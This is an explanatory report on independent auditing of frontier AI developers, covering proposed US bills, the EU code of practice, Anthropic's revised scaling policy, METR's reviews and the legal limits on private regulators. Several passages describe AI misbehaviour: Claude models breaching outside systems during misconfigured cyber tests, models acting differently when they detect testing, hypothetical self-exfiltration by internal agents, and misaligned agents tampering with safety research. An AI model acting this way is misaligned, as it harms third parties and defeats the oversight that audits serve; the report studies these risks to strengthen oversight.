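The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, went to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, later proposed a revised version. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares that version with two rival proposals. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act drops the original's most contentious clause. If it passed, developers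 might face both federal and Illinois audits, unless Illinois accepted the federal audit as equivalent. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That reverses the burden in the original FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer release a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger. If the evidence about a model were unclear, the FRONTIER Act would allow the release, while the MONITOR Act would block it until the government was satisfied. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow or understaffed regulator could therefore delay harmless models too.

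The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. METR's staff have a similar position at Anthropic, but at Anthropic's invitation and on terms it agreed to. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

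### The European code of practice

The European Union relies on outside testing more than on audits. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. In the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests.

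A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it weakens a developer's incentive to help new ones get started. The Illinois Act has no exemption for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor.

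## Who writes the rules that the auditor applies?

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework, while an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So a developer could pass one audit and fail the other without changing anything. There are four main possibilities for who writes the rules. In the table, a "clean" opinion means the auditor reports no serious problem.

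| Standard | Who holds the discretion | What a clean opinion means |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | The developer, which chooses the risks, thresholds and safeguards and can revise them | The developer did what it said it would do |
| A common industry code | The companies that write the code, and any agency that must approve it | The developer did what its competitors also agreed to do |
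| A detailed public rule | The legislature or agency that writes the rule | The model and its safeguards passed the specified tests |
| A broad public outcome, such as "adequate" mitigation of catastrophic risk | The auditor, unless an agency defines the terms | The auditor thinks the remaining risk is acceptable |

An auditor checks compliance when applying a framework, a code or a detailed rule, and has to assess adequacy only when the rule sets a broad outcome.

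Developers' frameworks differ enough that it matters who writes the rules. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) notes that Meta's framework required safeguards only if a model had every capability that a given attack would need, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had some of them. Of two similar models from different developers, one could therefore require safeguards while the other did not, and both developers could pass a compliance audit.

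Ayobami would replace the companies' thresholds with a public list of tasks for each of four risk levels. One third-level task is doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A developer could release a model at that level only with safeguards that reduced the risk to medium. The list is much more precise than a phrase such as "significant uplift", but applying it still requires judgment. A model would also reach a level by doing an unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence, and somebody would have to decide what counts as equal.

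A public rule can also set one part of a test and leave the rest to companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the economic scenarios in their own stress tests. After a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to project their losses.

### One model, five opinions

Suppose five auditors examine Tarn 3, the invented model from earlier, and agree on these facts:

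- With its filters off, the model reliably helps a novice with four of the five steps in making a certain biological weapon. It fails at the fifth.
- With its filters on, outside testers got dangerous help in 10 of 200 attempts.
- Tarn ran every test that its framework requires.

Tarn's framework rules out releasing a model that would give a novice "substantial" help, and under Tarn's internal guidance, help is substantial only if it covers every step. Tarn's standard is invented, as are the others in this table.

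| Standard | Requirement | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's framework | No release if the model gives substantial help, meaning help with all five steps | Pass |
| Industry code | Filters must stop at least 90 per cent of testers' attempts | Pass, at 95 per cent |
| Detailed public rule | If a model can help with any step, filters must stop at least 99 per cent of attempts | Fail |
| Broad outcome, first auditor | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | Pass |
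| Broad outcome, second auditor | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | Fail |

The first outcome auditor thinks the fifth step is so difficult that very few novices would complete it alone. The second expects some novices to find help elsewhere, and points out that an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

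Nobody has made a mistake here, and Tarn could truthfully advertise that it passed an independent audit. The public rule is the strictest of the compliance standards only because of the numbers in the example. If the rule had covered only a fixed list of known attacks, and all ten successes had come from a new method, Tarn would have passed. An outcome auditor could still have objected because the new method worked.

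### Reviews against a company's own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could voluntarily hire an outsider to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A separate kind of review would assess whether the framework is adequate. The paper uses the term "review" because an audit usually involves a more formal process and gives more assurance. The proposal has six parts, each with three levels of ambition.

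| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
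| Method | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Check a short list of specific controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and privately give key outsiders a summary | Publish the summary and privately give key outsiders the details |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
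| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two less demanding versions in their first review, but acknowledge that high-level documents give limited assurance about what staff do. A minimalist review could therefore end with a company announcing little more than that the review had taken place.

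The choice of method matters most in deciding who writes the standard. Many commitments are too vague for a company to break. For example, Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's framework that said the company "may" ask outside experts for their views before making certain final decisions. They suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation.

They also suggest translating each commitment into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can check. In one of their examples, the objective is to keep a safety case, the developer's argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each objective.

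This makes the review less subjective, but the developer, or a firm it hires, writes the controls. Tarn could satisfy its controls by naming its two monitors and holding every meeting, yet fail to achieve the objective because nobody noticed that the filters had become easier to bypass. Outsiders who see only the review's result cannot judge whether the controls were adequate, so a company that wants people to rely on its reviews should publish the controls too.

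### How Anthropic changed its framework

A compliance audit also depends on the framework staying the same, and Anthropic's framework changed considerably in 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised that if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have the corresponding safeguards in place or pause development and release. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

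*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the other changes. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. At higher thresholds, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. The new policy instead recommends this security for the whole industry. Anthropic also introduced public, non-binding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

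Suppose a future model crosses one of those higher thresholds and Anthropic releases it without the stronger security. Under the old policy, an auditor would normally have reported a breach, though a footnote could have excused Anthropic if a competitor had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but if competitors are close behind, the release could be fully compliant and an auditor could give a clean opinion.

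Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Its thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that they posed little risk, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Government action had been slow, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

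Anthropic also worried that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Williams and Freund mention another justification, that a developer facing a pause has a reason not to admit that its model has reached a threshold.

The change cost Anthropic some trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the revision was released, he wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz later argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that the company had still broken promises people relied on, although he credited it with saying so openly. Williams and Freund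 disliked the change at first but warmed to it because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They still fear that other developers will weaken their frameworks without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

A compliance auditor cannot settle what the rules should be. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a third party reviews the company's main procedural commitments about once a year, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer has no part in changing the policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

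Five versions of Anthropic's rules took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A review of the whole year would therefore have to apply at least six, including the one in force in January. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and logs the differences, so a reviewer can work out which rules applied when. Readers would learn more if the reviewer also said which of the company's actions would have broken the previous version.

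Legal duties to follow a framework may not apply to this policy, because Anthropic addresses them in a separate document. An audit required by law would presumably examine that document.

A company can also be stricter than its framework. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. But it can resume whenever it chooses. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei also wants a law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would resemble the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but would bind every developer.

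### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

With a public outcome standard, a developer cannot make its audit easier by rewriting a document, but the auditor has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Suppose an auditor estimates that Tarn 3 has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. If the model also speeds up medical research that saves several thousand lives a year, an auditor who compares only the averages will approve it. Another auditor might object that one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, or that a company has no right to impose this risk on people who never agreed to it.

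People could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about whether to release a model. Decisions like this normally belong to people whom voters can remove, but the FRONTIER Act would leave much of the judgment to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors outside voters' control.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have the same problem. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. Whoever judges the arguments will in effect set the acceptable level of risk.

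A legislature could instead make the political choice openly by setting a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe, but auditors would struggle to apply it. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that the evidence may not show whether a model is above or below the limit. The law would also need to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. An inconclusive study would block a release if the developer has to prove that the model is below the limit, but allow it if the auditor has to prove that the model is above it. ACUS's condition that private bodies should apply clear and objective standards is hard to meet here, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the outcome.

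### How much power can Congress give a private body?

American constitutional law also restricts private rule-making and enforcement. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body with a regulatory role under a statute must generally work under a government supervisor, as National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in 2023 that a private body may help an agency that keeps authority over how federal law is implemented, but may not create the law or keep full discretion over the regulations (quoted in Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*).

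The private nondelegation doctrine matters when Congress makes a private body's rules or decisions binding. It does not prevent voluntary audits, because an auditor that a developer hires under an ordinary contract exercises no federal power.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned FINRA's power to expel brokerage firms. FINRA sanctioned Alpine in 2022 and later sought to expel it through an expedited proceeding. Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too little government oversight or a government body whose structure violated the constitutional rules on appointing officials. On 22 November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from putting any expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would force the firm to close its securities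 business, which a later review could not undo.

Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes the ruling as a limited injunction, based on the court's view that Alpine was likely to win on this one point. The court did not decide the argument about appointments, and it left the rest of FINRA's system in place.

Courts have disagreed more sharply about horse racing. Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional because the Authority's rule-making was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules (Fifth Circuit, 2024).

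That repaired the rule-making but not the enforcement. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit found that the law gave private actors unsupervised power to enforce the rules, and The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* noted that this contradicted the Sixth Circuit. The Supreme Court put the decision on hold. According to Daily Racing Form's *Supreme Court instructs Fifth Circuit to issue new HISA ruling* (2025), the Court rejected a challenge in June 2025 to a federal communications fund that a private company helps run, and three days later told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the racing case in light of that ruling. It sent similar orders to the Sixth and Eighth Circuits.

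On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again accepted the arrangement for writing rules and rejected the one for enforcing them (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*). FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* describes a continuing split among the appeals courts, so the outcome of a challenge to an AI regulator may depend on where a developer sues.

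These cases suggest that an AI industry body could draft binding rules if an agency could reject and rewrite them, which is the arrangement Thomas proposes. Letting the body impose penalties is riskier. An agency would almost certainly have to review an order expelling a developer from the industry before it took effect. Suspending a single model is easier to reverse, but Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that lost two months to a mistaken suspension could not get them back, and would probably argue that the agency should have reviewed the suspension first.

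The same argument could arise in a regulatory market if a model needed a private auditor's approval before release. The FRONTIER Act looks safer because IVOs would assess and recommend, while the Secretary of Commerce would issue the orders. It would be safer still if the Under Secretary defined "acceptable" risk, since a court might object to giving a private body full discretion over such a vague term.

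### Can competitors write the rules together?

Developers who agree on a code without a statute behind it have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and agreements to restrict output almost automatically, but they usually judge technical standards by weighing their good and bad effects on competition. A shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon would probably be easy to defend. An agreement to wait three months before releasing any model, or to limit how fast models improve, would look more like a restriction on output.

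A safety motive is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and said that the argument against competition itself was one for Congress. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

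The way an industry adopts a standard can also break the law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies recruited people to join a standards association and vote against a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held that the company was not immune from antitrust liability, even though many governments later adopted the association's code as law.

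Congress can remove much of the antitrust risk. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate the conduct of rival firms without triggering antitrust liability because Congress put the system into statute. He wants the same protection for AI developers, with a supervising agency to check how they use it.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was referring to this kind of coordination when he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, CNA reports, said the dispute was over who writes them, who takes part, and whose interests they protect. Altman defended working together by saying the industry needs enough time to develop AI safely. He may be right, but he does not answer Gomez's question about who takes part. An agreement to take more time is also the kind with the most antitrust risk.

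Thomas's better reply is that public comment would let new developers and their investors object to an anticompetitive rule before it took effect. Cohere would benefit from weaker rivals, so its word alone doesn't show that a rule is unfair, but an agency could examine the rule and decide. The body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been planning would have no agency overseeing it and no statute protecting its members from an antitrust lawsuit.

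## What can an auditor of an AI developer find out?

An auditor can judge a developer only on the evidence it can get, and the developer holds most of it. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and these developers can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

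### What each kind of access can show

The table uses Tarn, the invented developer, as an example.

| Access | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What Tarn promised, and whether its promises are clear and consistent | Whether staff keep the promises |
| Queries to the model | How the product responds to the auditor's questions and attacks | How other versions behave, such as one without filters |
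| Model internals (the numbers that make up the model, and its activity as it runs) | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out | Whether Tarn's safeguards would contain those abilities |
| Training records | What data and rewards Tarn used, whether test questions leaked into the training data, how fast its models are improving | Whether the training had the effect Tarn wanted |
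| Internal deployments | What unreleased models may do on Tarn's own systems, and who watches them | What the models would do with more freedom |
| Logs | What the models did | Anything Tarn did not record or hand over |
| Staff interviews | How people made decisions, and whether they follow the written procedures | Anything staff do not know or do not dare to mention |

An auditor can test whether the released product refuses dangerous questions by asking it some. Checking claims about the company usually requires several kinds of access. Suppose Tarn says it would notice if one of its internal agents tried to copy itself to an outside server. The auditor would have to check what the agent is allowed to do, stage an attempt, look for the alarm in the logs, and ask the person on duty how they responded.

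Logs are the most direct record of a model's behaviour, but somebody has to decide which ones to search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

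METR's involvement helped uncover an incident before METR had read anything. But an auditor with only the first set of transcripts could not have found that incident, and the larger search relied partly on the judgment of a model from the same family as those that caused the incidents.

Interviews can tell an auditor which documents to ask for, though the OpenAI dismissals may have made some employees reluctant to talk. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines interviews with an examination of a system's data, models and test results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues interview people at every stage, from the leaders who approve a system to the people it affects. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, both far simpler to audit than a frontier developer. They examine both process and results because each is an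 incomplete signal of quality, and they do not claim to have shown that a better process produces a safer system.

Developers have real secrets to protect, and Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect them while still giving auditors access. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The summary would need checking, since it could omit the most important information.

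### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same favourable verdict can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deception.

An AAL-1 audit lasts for a limited time, relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. At Tarn, the auditor might test Tarn 3, read the company's description of its filters, and give an opinion on that model. Readers would learn little about the security of Tarn's servers or the models it uses internally.

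At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole company. The auditor might inspect Tarn's servers, examine the permissions of its internal agents, and compare what managers told the board with the test results. Readers could then have some confidence in Tarn as a company, though determined managers might still hide something.

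At AAL-3, the auditor would take fewer assumptions on trust across the full range of systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. For instance, the auditor would have to know that Tarn was not training an undeclared model in a rented data centre.

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so they call for research and early trials.

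METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and a large amount of internal data. But it addressed a narrow set of questions and relied mostly on figures that Anthropic supplied. It was also far from AAL-4. In 2025, METR said that its review practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

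METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models since 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal documents and written answers to questions, and it interviewed staff. In a March 2026 review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its assessment, answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR's own test results for the model.

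The October 2026 review was more limited, covering one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. In that section, Anthropic considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The argument rests on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It concedes that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

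Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

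Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. However, the public risk report left out examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

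### METR's November assessment

The evaluators had far better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a large speed-up could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

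Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

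METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure is hard to interpret because the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Employees might be overestimating the benefit, or AI might be speeding up tasks that were not holding progress back.

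METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop further progress over the following 12 months. It found no strong sign of any, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor who had spent a month less at the company might have published a different answer.

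### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. This reliance matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it.

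Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because other developers could follow a precise account of what speeds up AI research. But a company with trade secrets also has a commercial reason to make it, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions served safety.

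Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, makes the best case for publishing more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. Published evidence would let competitors copy safety practices that work and let scientists outside the industry help set standards. It would also expose bad evaluators. If only verdicts are published, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

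OpenAI published its own findings later in November. They included richer data and showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The companies may be progressing at different rates. But readers had to choose between an independent assessment missing most of the key evidence and OpenAI's fuller account of itself.

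### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August statements about the pace of its research. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

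Even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter, because a company's policy may require it to act at a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR and Anthropic therefore still disagreed about what the evidence from existing models showed.

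METR had to read both versions to notice that the public wording was firmer than the private wording, but it did not need to run any tests.

### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the argument

In both autumn reviews of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Reporting only that agreement would mislead people about the October review, where METR did not think the company's evidence was good enough. METR had made a similar criticism in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. This did not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

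Suppose Tarn argues that Tarn 3 is safe because its filters stop almost every attack. The auditor finds that the filters are poor but thinks the model knows too little biology to be dangerous, so both call the risk low. A year later, Tarn releases a model that knows much more biology, behind the same filters. The auditor's reason for calling the risk low no longer applies, and Tarn's argument still fails because the filters are poor. The October review leaves Anthropic in a similar position, because METR's agreement depended mainly on limits to the models' capabilities, and those capabilities are growing quickly.

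How much a favourable opinion is worth also depends on whether the auditor would have noticed a problem. Imagine that, before an audit, there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's risk is high. If the risk is really low, the auditor will say so 95 per cent of the time. If it is really high, a weak audit will still call it low 60 per cent of the time, and a strong one only 5 per cent. After a favourable opinion, the chance that the risk is high becomes:

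- weak audit: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 7 per cent
- strong audit: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.6 per cent

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real error rates of AI audits. But the weak audit barely changes what a reader should believe, even though its opinion could be worded exactly like the strong audit's. An auditor should therefore report how likely it was to catch a problem, as METR did in October when it expressed doubt about its own methods.

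### Limits of testing

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so testers have to use proxies, which can measure the wrong thing. METR's November estimate relied on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on these may not carry over to vaguer work. METR said the index might exaggerate the acceleration for this reason, but had also sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact was growing. The problem is worse for safety scores, where Cotra says it is hard to tell whether a company's training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Tests can also become too easy. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research ability were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. A model may also recognise that it is being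 tested and behave differently, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Auditors can also miss changes that happen between audits. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one more internal model. A safeguard could also fail and be fixed between two annual audits. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap concerning known chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months. It revised its earlier risk rating for those weapons as a result.

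Audits that begin when a product is released miss what happened before release. In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was available only inside the company, and Anthropic considers its own use of misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. A misaligned agent inside a developer might tamper with safety research or with the training of the next model without any customer seeing it.

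METR tried to address this in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, and except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that repeating such company-wide assessments at regular intervals looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing single models at release. Quarterly assessments, for example, can cover unannounced models, provided the company discloses them to the assessor.

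### What should an auditor do about missing evidence?

If a developer refuses to show an auditor something, the auditor can assume the worst or make its best guess. Making a best guess, as explained earlier, rewards the developer for hiding bad news. But if the auditor gives bad scores for refusals, Shlegeris warns, the developer can tell people that the auditor has no idea what is going on. That claim will especially convince the developer's own staff, who can see that things are better than the score implies.

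The two approaches can give the same estimate. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance of stealing a model from each of five developers in a given year, and a 20 per cent chance for each of five others. An auditor that knows nothing about a particular developer would guess 11 per cent. If it assigned that figure to every developer that stayed silent, the five secure developers would want to disclose their defences and the other five would not. Once the secure ones had done so, the auditor could infer that the silent ones were insecure, and its best guess for them would be 20 per cent, the same as the worst case.

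A secure developer may have good reason to stay silent, since describing its defences could help thieves. If two of the five secure developers did so, the silent group would contain five developers with a risk of 20 per cent and two with a risk of 2 per cent, for an average of about 15 per cent. An auditor who assumed 20 per cent for all seven would overstate the risk at the two secure developers, while one who assumed 15 per cent would understate it at the other five.

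It helps to let the auditor see what the public cannot, because a secure developer then has much less excuse for refusing to show its defences. It can show them to a few people under a confidentiality agreement without helping thieves. If a developer still refuses, it is reasonable to assume that its defences are weak, particularly if the auditor's opinion determines whether a model may be released.

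The same penalty would make little sense for evidence that the developer lets the auditor see but not publish, because the auditor does not have to guess what that evidence shows, although its readers do. METR's terms with Anthropic let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A reader of the November assessment could therefore treat the doubling as METR's judgment, and wait for evidence before treating it as an established fact.

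## Who chooses and pays the auditor?

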